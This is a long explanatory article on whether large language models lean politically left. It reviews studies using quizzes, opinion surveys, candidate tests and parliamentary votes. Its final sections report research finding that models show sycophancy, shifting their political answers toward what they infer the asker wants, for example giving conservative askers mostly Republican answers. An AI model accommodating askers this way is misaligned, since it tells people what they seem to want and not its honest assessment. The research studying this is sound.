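# Do large language models lean left, and is the lean a bias?

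## What it means to say that a language model leans left

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one short piece at a time. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on such models. For several years, researchers have tested the models' politics by giving them quizzes, showing their answers to voters, and sorting their written replies by political leaning. In most of these studies, the answers fall left of centre, at least by American standards.

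The finding became a public dispute in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. "Woke" is a hostile term for left-wing views on race and gender. According to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), the order was the first explicit US attempt to shape the ideology of AI. Senator Markey, a Democrat, wrote to AI companies that it was unconstitutional and urged them to fight it. By January 2026 the dispute had reached the Pentagon. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised AI that "will not be woke" and, according to Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026), described a contract dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in the same terms.

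### Where politics can enter a model

Schaul (2026) tested chatbots for the Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* and named three sources of political content in their answers: the text a model learns from, the ratings that hired workers give its answers, and the instructions a company adds when the product runs.

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of web pages, books and news. After each prediction, the developer slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more probable. The result, which researchers call a base model, continues whatever text it receives. It picks up opinions along with grammar, because both help to predict what people write.

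Only a small part of the text that language models are trained on is political, and more of that part leans left than right. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training collections of three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the main OLMo 3 collection, 3.8% of the documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. The other 94% were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Every collection held more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The most uneven, at more than six to one, was a set of example conversations for the later tuning of OLMo 3. The models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly with the positions in their training text (0.88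 on average). But eight issues is a small sample, and Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation does not establish that changing the text would change the model.

A base model makes a poor assistant, so the company tunes it. Workers write sample answers and compare pairs of answers, and the company adjusts the model until it tends to produce the kind they preferred. The opinions of those workers, and of the company that instructs them, can get into the model this way, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023). Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, whose research it covers, compared nine models of that time with American opinion surveys. Models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of conservative, less educated and poorer people, while models tuned on human ratings tended towards the views of liberal, better educated and richer people.

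Tuning also affects how models judge disputes between countries. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked the base and tuned versions of seven small models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a made-up incident, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft. Six of the seven base versions showed little preference. After tuning, six of the seven models had shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had gone from neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have preferences that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out. And Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 was already on the same side of the issues as the finished one, only less firmly. It is therefore still unclear where the left lean comes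 from. Evidence from one model family can't settle the question, but it is at least plausible that the lean comes from the text used to train the base model and that tuning strengthens it.

Finally, a chatbot's instructions can shift the politics of its answers without any retraining. The company's software puts these instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question to set such things as tone and length. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) summarises a Stanford-Dartmouth study of models from eight companies, in which telling a model to be neutral made readers see less slant.

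### Left and right

The terms "left" and "right" come from the seating of the French parliament after the Revolution, when radicals sat on the left and aristocrats on the right. In the United States today, they match the parties fairly closely. The left, mostly Democrats, tends to want higher taxes on the wealthy, public health insurance for everyone and stronger protection for minorities and the environment. The right, mostly Republicans, tends to want lower taxes, freer markets, gun rights and tighter limits on abortion. Ceron and colleagues found a similar split in the topics of the training text. Left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones about taxation, Christianity, gun laws and policing.

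Whether a view counts as left-wing depends on the country. No member state of the European Union has the death penalty, and most conservative parties there do not want it back, so knowing that a German opposes it tells you little about how he votes. Public health care is a left-wing cause in the United States but has broad support across parties in Britain. An American liberal is on the left, while in much of Europe a liberal is someone who favours free markets. Ceron and colleagues, who took their test statements from European voting guides, use the word in both senses. The models they tested supported a "liberal society" and opposed "liberal economic policy", and both results count as left-leaning.

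In America the death penalty divides the parties. Pew Research Center found in July 2026 that 84% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats favoured it. *Facts About the Death Penalty* (Anderson, 2025) reports Gallup's 2025 figures as 81% and 32%. This gap is the reason to count "abolish" as the left answer in an American test, though Pew's figure for Democrats shows that not everyone on the left would give it.

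The public as a whole is not a fixed reference point either. In June 2026, Schaul wrote that a majority of Americans had consistently supported the death penalty for decades. In November, Gallup put support at 49%, its first reading below half since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*), with 45% opposed (Miller, 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). Pew's July figure for all adults was 66%. Part of the difference may come from how the polls were conducted. Pew Research Center's *Greater support for death penalty in online panel surveys than telephone surveys* reported that in September 2019, 65% of people in an online panel favoured the death penalty, compared with 55% of those reached by telephone.

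### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that "AI is left-wing" may mean any of these:

- On a political quiz, the model picks the answers that the quiz counts as left.
- People who read its prose see a slant to the left.
- Its texts argue for positions that the left holds.
- Its makers intended it to favour the left.

Each needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. The death penalty is an example. In the Stanford-Dartmouth study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty or retain it. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. The answer argued for a left position, and American readers placed it on the left. But nobody had given the model a quiz,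 and the answer is not evidence of what Alibaba wanted. China still executes people, so a Chinese company would be unlikely to campaign against capital punishment in America.

Other models answered the same question differently. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall shows a reply from Google's Gemini that readers scored as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova that they scored as fairly right-slanted.

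Conversely, a quiz can record a left answer without other evidence of a lean. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and, when one declined to choose, told it up to five times to pick an option. Most eventually did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often, and sometimes when it did choose, it added that the choice was arbitrary. If one of those arbitrary choices had been "abolish", the quiz would have recorded a left answer even though Claude had given no argument for abolition, written no essay that a reader could find slanted, and revealed nothing about Anthropic's aims.

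A maker's intentions do not reliably predict what its model writes. Gab, a right-wing social network, says that it built its chatbot Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". Arya was the most conservative of the seven on the Brookings quizzes, but when Schaul asked for short written answers in 2026, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. Elon Musk promotes Grok as "anti-woke", but in Schaul's test it took a wholly left-leaning position more often than a right-leaning one. The Decoder suggests that this is probably because Grok learned from the same data as the other chatbots, or even from their output.

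Evidence of intention has to come from what companies say and do. Musk supplied some in July 2025, when he apologised for Grok's "idiotic response" that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised a fix. In the version he released the next day, the answer was low birth rates. Critics who allege a deliberate tilt to the left most readily cite Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Founding Fathers in early 2024. The Spokesman-Review traces Republican complaints about AI bias back at least that far. Brookings thinks that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training, which would be deliberate but not intended to help a party.

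A chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence of what its developers intended. Markey's letter cites Grok's statement that xAI, its developer, "tried to train me to appeal to the right", but Grok produced that sentence by predicting text, as it produces every other sentence.

### Lean, slant, stance and bias

News coverage tends to call all of this "bias". Schaul looked at the arguments in written answers and found that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, reported the result for Fox News as "left-leaning bias 80% of the time". Harrison's headline also uses the phrase "partisan bias", although the study it covers measured readers' impressions. It helps to have separate words for the different things these tests measure.

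A model's *lean* is the average direction, left or right, of its answers as scored by a given instrument, meaning a set of questions and a scoring rule. A different instrument can give a different lean. In the Brookings tests, Grok scored clearly further right on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, than it had in earlier testing, but a quiz from Pew still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

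*Perceived slant* is the political direction that human readers see in a text, whether or not anyone intended it. It depends on the reader. Republicans, for example, saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did in the same answers.

*Stance* is a narrower term, meaning whether a text is for, against or balanced on one issue. Alibaba's answer takes a stance against the death penalty, and that would be just as true in Germany. Whether the answer is left-wing depends on where American parties stand on the issue.

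*Bias* is a systematic departure from a stated standard. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased because its readings depart from the true temperature. Without such a standard, we can say that a model leans, but not that it is biased. Ceron and colleagues write about *stances* because people often assume that a bias needs correcting, and the researchers wanted a word for opinions they could detect in the text.

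A standard is easier to find for some questions than for others. A *factual question* is one that evidence can settle, such as whether vaccines cause autism (they do not), and the standard is the right answer. A *value question* is one that people can dispute while agreeing on the facts. Hall puts the death penalty in this group. He told Schaul that on most political questions you take the facts "and then you have to add your values on top of ...".

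Many political questions have both a factual part and a value part. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a factual question, though good evidence on it is hard to get. Whether the state may execute murderers, even if doing so deters murder, is a value question. In Pew's survey, 85% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats called the death penalty morally justified for crimes like murder, and evidence about deterrence alone would not settle that disagreement. A model can answer the factual part by reporting the deterrence research accurately, but if it says the death penalty should be abolished, it is also making a value judgment, which evidence cannot prove right or wrong.

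## Lean measured by political questionnaires

The most common way to measure a model's lean is to give it a political quiz written for people. Researchers ask the questions one at a time, usually each in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. They list the permitted answers and tell the model to pick one. Since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, they ask it several times and keep the average or the most frequent answer. Then they score the answers as they would a person's to place the model on the quiz's scale.

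The score depends on the quiz's *keyed answers*, the answers its authors count as left or right, such as "abolish" on the death penalty in an American quiz. Most researchers use a *default prompt*, plain wording with no information about the asker, because a hint about the asker's politics can change the model's answers.

### The Political Compass and other quizzes

Many studies use the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, as Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. The answers yield two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economic questions (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). A model at (−3, −4) is somewhat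 left-wing on the economy and somewhat libertarian on matters such as religion, sex and authority.

The quiz's makers do not publish the scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and working back from the scores. Only 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, while 43 affect the social one. One statement, about multinationals and monopolies, affects neither. But changing the answer to an economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same change to a social statement moves the social coordinate by 0.47. Debevc and colleagues also warn that the middle of the compass is not necessarily where the average voter of any country stands, and that the statements have hardly changed since 2001. Maxim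 Lott, whose website Tracking AI puts the quiz to chatbots every day, considers the unchanging statements an advantage because they make results comparable over time.

Pew's Political Typology Quiz has only 16 questions and places people on a single scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Some questions are about the parties themselves, including one where people rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. A lean is measured against a standard of neutrality, or *reference point*. Pew compares each result with the American population, so the quiz's reference point is public opinion instead of the middle of a scale.

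Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave both quizzes and nine others to 24 chatbots, ten times each, in the winter of 2023–24. On the Political Compass, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. Nine of the other ten quizzes also put most of them left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrists. Rozado calls that result a substantial outlier, though nobody has shown that the Nolan Test is the one that's wrong. The economic average also depends on few answers. By the weights that Debevc and colleagues recovered, changing four answers from one extreme to the other would have moved the average chatbot past the centre.

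### Turning answers into a score

Suppose that a five-question quiz scores each answer from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right), and that a model's answers score −1, −1, +1, −2 and 0. They add up to −3, so the average is −0.6. If the 0 was a refusal and the researcher drops it, the same −3 is divided by four and the average becomes −0.75. The measured lean is then a quarter larger, even though the model's responses haven't changed.

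Refusals are common enough for this to matter. In Rozado's tests, an average of 11% of the chatbots' replies gave none of the permitted answers. For GPT-4, the share was 33%, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. Rozado repeated such questions up to ten times and left them blank if that failed. Three of the quizzes do not accept blanks, so on those Rozado's software picked an answer at random. This happened only 105 times in 96,240 questions.

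Others treat refusals differently. Lott also asks up to ten times, but if the chatbot never answers, the site reuses the chatbot's most recent answer from an earlier day. A chatbot that has stopped answering a question can therefore still be scored on its old answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a study of Swiss politics, records a refusal as the neutral midpoint, which pulls the score of a model that often refuses towards the centre. None of these choices is unreasonable, but they can lead two studies to report different leans for the same model, and a reader who sees only the final chart can't tell that this is the reason.

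### Comparing a model with survey respondents

The people who write a political quiz decide which answers are left-wing. Researchers can avoid relying on that judgment by asking a model questions from an opinion poll and checking whose answers it resembles. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans and the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and people over 65.

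They read off the probabilities the model gave to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next word, rather than asking it to choose. They then scaled these probabilities to add up to 100%, which gave a distribution of answers they could compare with that of a group of people. They scored refusals separately.

They compared two spreads using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one spread into the other. It accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". A measure that ignored the order would treat both models as equally wrong.

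The calculation is simple when the options form a scale. For each option, add up the share of answers at that option or any before it. Take the gap between the two running totals, ignoring its sign, and add up the gaps. Then divide by the number of options minus one, so that the result lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (as far apart as possible). Here is an invented question with four options, with Democrats at 50/30/15/5, Republicans at 10/20/30/40 and a model at 60/30/10/0:

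| Running total (%) | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Republicans | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Model | 60 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The gaps between the model and the Democrats are 10, 10 and 5 points, which add up to 25 points, or 0.25. Dividing by three gives a distance of 0.083. The gaps between the model and the Republicans are 50, 60 and 40 points, which add up to 1.5, and dividing by three gives a distance of 0.5. Santurkar and colleagues subtract each distance from 1 and average the results over all the questions, so a higher score means closer agreement.

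The model in the example is much closer to Democrats, but it underrepresents their minority view. One Democrat in five chose option 3 or 4, but the model gives those options only 10%. Santurkar and colleagues found much larger distortions in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, which gave more than 99% approval to Joe Biden. A model can exaggerate a group's majority view so much that it leaves out the minority view, and still be closer to that group than to any other.

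A model that is closer to liberals than to conservatives is not necessarily close to liberals. Text-davinci-003 agreed more with liberals (0.721) than with people who called themselves very conservative (0.661). But Ada, an older and smaller OpenAI model without the later tuning, scored 0.798 with liberals and 0.811 with the very conservative. The tuned model therefore leaned more liberal than Ada but agreed with liberals less.

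A model that answers at random can appear to favor one party. In the invented question, a model that gave each option 25% would be 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.167 from the Republicans, because the Republicans' answers are more spread out. Some of the conservative tilt that Santurkar and colleagues found in base models could have arisen this way, since base models are bad at multiple-choice questions.

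Santurkar and colleagues' measure also averages over subjects, although the generally liberal models gave conservative answers on religion. The distance between a model's answers and a group's answers is not a measure of error, because the calculation does not establish whose answers the model should match. The researchers call their data a probe rather than a benchmark, and Santurkar told Stanford HAI that they were not saying whether either tilt was good or bad.

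### Seven chatbots on two quizzes

The Brookings test covered five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) and two from conservative social networks (Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search). The researchers gave them the Political Compass and the Pew quiz around the end of September 2025, using Rozado's wording to make the results comparable with Rozado's. The prompt asked for "a sense of your preferences" on each statement and told the chatbot to choose the most appropriate of the listed answers. The researchers put each question in a new chat and repeated that instruction up to five times if necessary. They generated three answers to each question and recorded the most frequent one, or the middle one if all three differed.

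Most of the chatbots answered after one or two reminders. Gemini never did, replying that, as an AI, it had no political beliefs or personal preferences. The quizzes therefore produced no result for it, which is different from finding no lean. Claude's frequent refusals began with Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released during the testing. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had regularly picked an answer, always adding that the debate was complex. When asked to rate the two parties, nearly every chatbot gave both a 50 or declined.

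The mainstream chatbots that did answer were still left of centre, though Grok had moved right on the Political Compass while coming out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Brookings cites a New York Times analysis that may help explain the move. The newspaper put the same political questions to the May and July 2025 versions of Grok, and the answers moved right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy. Such retraining can change many individual answers without changing a model's general outlook, if it has one, so whether a quiz detects the change depends on its questions.

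Arya, the most conservative of the seven, rated Republicans at 70 and Democrats at 20, but its answers were inconsistent. On 42.5% of the 80 questions, its three answers were not all the same, and it sometimes jumbled the words of the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". The researchers entered only the most frequent answer, so a statement on which Arya's answers varied counted as much as one on which they did not. Brookings lists this as a limitation.

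Truth Social's Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets in response to every question, but its answers still put it left of centre on both axes of the Political Compass and among the "outsider left" on Pew's scale. This is probably because Truth Search runs on the AI search engine Perplexity, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the list of sources.

### Candidate tests and real votes

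Instead of the Political Compass, European researchers can use the quizzes that newspapers and public bodies in many countries publish before elections. Candidates or parties answer these quizzes as well as voters, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of actual politicians. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave Danish candidate tests to models from several families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All of the models came out at the centre or to its left, near parties such as the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, as the University of Copenhagen reported in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

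Brandl's team also asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers. The chatbots over-recommended one party on the far left (the Red–Green Alliance), one in the centre (the Moderates) and one on the free-market right (Liberal Alliance), so the left lean on the quiz did not carry over to the recommendations. Some chatbots never put the Conservatives or Venstre, both long-established parties of the right, in first place.

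The contrast is sharper in Germany. Barmettler cites a finding that models' answers to the country's 2025 voting quiz agreed with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time. But when Atkinson and Saproza (2026) asked a model for voting advice in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, it recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard formula that matches voters with parties on the issues they care about. It hardly ever recommended Die Linke, on the far left. A lean on a quiz evidently does not predict which party a chatbot will recommend. The advice would still have brought most respondents' votes closer to their own views.

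Political quizzes have few questions, and someone has to select them. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), Chen, Burakowski and colleagues instead used motions that parliaments had voted on, with 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and asked each model to vote for or against the proposed action. Most of the models were small or old by current standards, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing parties, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's VOX. Rewording the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern.

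Chen and colleagues also used political scientists' ratings of the parties to place the models on an economic scale and a cultural one, and here the same votes gave a less clear-cut result. In the Dutch case, the models were near the centre-left on the economic scale, but on the cultural scale they were far from the Greens and close to the Christian Democrats.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that needs no outside scale, presenting the same motion with and without a party's name attached. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini in particular supported motions less often when they were attributed to right-wing parties. Since only the name changed, the content of the motions cannot explain the difference.

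One weakness of voting tests is that a model may vote yes regardless of the proposal. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B voted for all but four of the proposals put to them. Their votes matched those of the centre-left and liberal groups best. But a program that always answered "for" would have matched much the same groups, because those groups vote for most of what reaches the floor. Anyone who calls such a match a lean should first check how often the model votes no.

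Barmettler's study is the most direct challenge to the questionnaires, because it compares models' answers to a quiz with their votes on real referendums in the same country. On Smartvote, a Swiss quiz that matches voters with candidates, 66 models agreed most with the left and least with the right, as in earlier work. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models. These eight agreed more with the Social Democrats than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, by 4 percentage points, but more with Die Mitte on the referendums, by 22 points.

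Two of the eight models showed hardly any political preference. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler interprets these rejections as an aversion to change.

The lean may not disappear when the decision is real. The prompts gave the title and date of each referendum, and GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of 48 cases, so many of the results may have been in its training text. Reproducing those results would also push a model towards the centre parties, which are often on the winning side in Switzerland. Chen and colleagues also used real decisions and found a left lean, though with older models and in other countries. For now, the left lean is much better established for general statements than for concrete proposals.

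### Forced choices and changed wording

Röttger and colleagues published the best-known criticism of the method in 2024. They reviewed 12 earlier studies that had used the Political Compass on language models and found that 10 had forced the model to pick one of the listed answers. Only three had tested whether rewording the prompt changed the result.

They then gave the quiz to ten models of the time without instructing them to choose an answer. Four, including both versions of GPT-4, did not give a single valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of these failed answers, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% included arguments for both sides. The researchers tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would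 die. Some models then chose an answer, but the GPT-4 models almost never did, and the Llama 2 models did so less often once the threats began.

If a model consistently takes the same side under pressure, that pattern is worth knowing about and may show up elsewhere. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side taken only under pressure reveals little about the model, which seems too strong. But answers given under pressure are a poor guide to what users see. Few people ask a chatbot to strongly agree or disagree with a slogan, and when Röttger and colleagues asked for free text instead, two models reversed their position on about a third of the statements.

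Small changes in wording also changed the results substantially. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral 7B how it "perceives" each statement instead of asking for its "perspective", its coordinates moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). GPT-3.5's two most distant results were (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4). Both differences were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

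Debevc and colleagues based a measuring method on this criticism. They used 300 configurations for each model instead of one prompt, varying the instructions, the language, the order and labels of the options, and several other features. They tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. Changing the language typically moved a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, with no clear difference between widely and less widely spoken languages.

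Debevc and colleagues' most useful result is that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, so it looks markedly authoritarian although it has ignored every statement. The social statements are unbalanced, with agreement counting in one direction on 31 of them and in the other on 12. The researchers therefore reversed the options and their labels and averaged the results, which cancels out any preference for a position or a letter but not a habit of agreeing with everything.

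Language can matter far more when the question is about a particular country. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 disputes, including Crimea, Kashmir and the Aegean islands. The models kept the same stance under every kind of prompt in only 118 of 216 cases. Changing the language had the greatest effect, and models tended to side with the country whose language the question was in. The disputes are mostly not left–right ones, but the results show that an English-language test can miss a good deal of the variation in a model's stances.

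### What survives the criticism

The defence of the quizzes is that their results differ far more on how far a model leans than on which way. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the Political Compass for that reason, citing the agreement Rozado found across quizzes, though it concedes that fixed options cannot capture everything in a written answer. Röttger and colleagues' own results support this defence, since both models they tested for wording stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass however the question was phrased.

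Averaged over the 300 configurations, the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested were also in that quarter. On economic statements, 71% of the largest Gemma model's individual answers and 67% of the largest Qwen model's pointed left, and the rest pointed right, compared with the even split expected by chance.

The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 50% and sat near the middle of the compass. This doesn't show that it is centrist, because its answers had no detectable connection with the content of the statements, and random answers average out to the middle. Rozado found that base models also scored near the centre, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports the same for three quizzes. These scores may also reflect random answers, since 42% of the base models' replies in Rozado's tests were not valid answers. They are therefore weak evidence that the lean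 comes from tuning.

The exact coordinates are much less reliable than the direction. If translating the questions can move a model by half a point or more, a gap of that size between two chatbots does not show that one is further left, unless the researchers varied the wording for both. An instruction can also move the coordinates without changing the direction much. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of its economic answers that were "strongly" one way or the other fell from 61% to 21%, which brings a score closer to zero. The share that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%.

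## Lean that changes with the person asking

A quiz score is a fixed property of a model only if the model gives much the same answers to everyone, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. Language models are prone to *accommodation*, also called sycophancy, which means shifting their answers towards what the asker seems to want. Tuning plausibly encourages this, because people who compare answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. Even with the default prompt, a model can respond as if it had been told something about the asker.

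### The same questions from a different asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how far a model's lean depends on who is asking. In April 2026 they gave six models the Political Compass test, 25 questions from Pew's typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. For the survey questions, they used the Wasserstein distance to determine whether each answer was closer to the Democrats' answers or the Republicans'.

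With the default prompt, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. They were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the survey questions, and on 70–77% of the 500 questions that divide the parties most. A habit of agreeing does not explain the left lean on the Political Compass, since Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer and only 20 where it is the left-wing answer.

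They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions with an opening sentence about the asker. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat." The questions and permitted answers stayed the same. In all, the experiment produced 30,990 responses.

| Asker | Questions on which the six models were closer to Democrats |
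|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Nobody named | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Every model gave the conservative Republican mostly Republican answers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47. Five of the six models crossed the centre, and the sixth, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50. Further runs of the survey questions, including one with the randomness turned off, gave similar rightward shifts.

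A model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican, in which case the shift would come from following an instruction. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner et al., 2025) found that researchers measure sycophancy in five different ways and have trouble telling it apart from related behaviour. Törnberg and Schimmel also tried a subtler cue, describing the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who was studying policy attitudes. That cue is hard to mistake for a request to play a conservative, and it still moved the answers to the right, though by less. This smaller shift is therefore better evidence of accommodation than the larger one. When the asker was described as a researcher from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the answers changed little.

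### Accommodation or a ceiling?

On average, the models' answers shifted about eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one. They moved 0.081 closer to Republicans' answers when the asker was conservative, and 0.010 closer to Democrats' answers when the asker was progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were already answering as if a progressive had asked, so saying so made little difference.

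But a model that is already on the left has less room to move left, whoever it assumes is asking. A model that is closer to Democrats on 75% of the questions can move at most 25 points further left, but up to 75 points to the right. Most of the asymmetry disappears when each shift is measured as a share of the room available in that direction. The progressive cue moved the models roughly half as far as they could go, and the conservative cue moved them between 40% and 80% as far, depending on the model.

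The distance measure also makes the leftward shift look smaller. In the main experiment each model gave one answer to each question, while the Democrats' answers were spread over several options. In the invented question from the previous section, 50% of Democrats chose the first option, 30% the second, 15% the third and 5% the fourth. A model that picks either the first or the second option is 0.25 away from the Democrats, so moving from the second to the first, which is as far left as the question allows, would count as no movement. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the mean distance from the Democrats did not fall under the progressive cue, so there was no longer a meaningful ratio to report, and the figure of eight shouldn't be treated as stable.

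Across the six models, those that leaned further left at baseline tended to shift further right when given a conservative cue, with a correlation of +0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel cite this to support their interpretation, arguing that a model with a firm ideology should resist the cue.

This correlation is weak evidence. With only six models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so it includes no relationship at all. The calculation also builds in a correlation, because the shift is the difference between the new answers and the baseline. If the six baseline scores and the six later scores were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the baseline would still correlate with the shift at about 0.71. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that limits at either end of the scale would produce the same pattern. The correlation is some evidence against the view that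 the models hold fixed left-wing positions, but it does not distinguish accommodation to an imagined progressive from a lack of room to move on the scale.

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, show that how far a model shifts depends partly on where it starts. They gave seven models a 70-question quiz, with system prompts telling them to hold views of various kinds and strengths. This role-play tests obedience more than accommodation, but the starting point matters in the same way. On scales from 0 to 100, a hardline free-market role moved the models by 52 points on average and a radical left-wing one by 38. Yet the models finished closer to the left-wing extreme (8 points away) than to the free-market one (11 points away), because they had started much closer to it. The starting point does not fully explain the results on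 social questions, where the models moved further towards the authoritarian role than the libertarian one and also finished closer to it.

A different baseline can reverse the asymmetry. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models about subjects such as climate, immigration and abortion, with a short biography of the user before each question. Measured from their answers to a user described as politically neutral, six of eight models moved further for a liberal user than for a conservative one. GPT-6 Luna, for example, moved 0.51 points on a five-point scale for the liberal and 0.17 for the conservative. Perhaps calling the user neutral had already moved the models to the right of their default, which would leave them more room to move left. The questions were also different and came from three countries. Whatever the explanation, it would be wrong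 to conclude that models in general accommodate conservatives more than liberals.

### Who the models take the asker to be

If the asymmetry settles little, the case for accommodation under the default prompt has to rest on more direct evidence. The argument goes like this:

- With the default prompt, the models lean left.
- Their answers shift towards what they expect the asker to want.
- When nobody is named, they expect the asker to want a left-leaning answer.
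- Therefore, part of the lean under the default prompt is accommodation.

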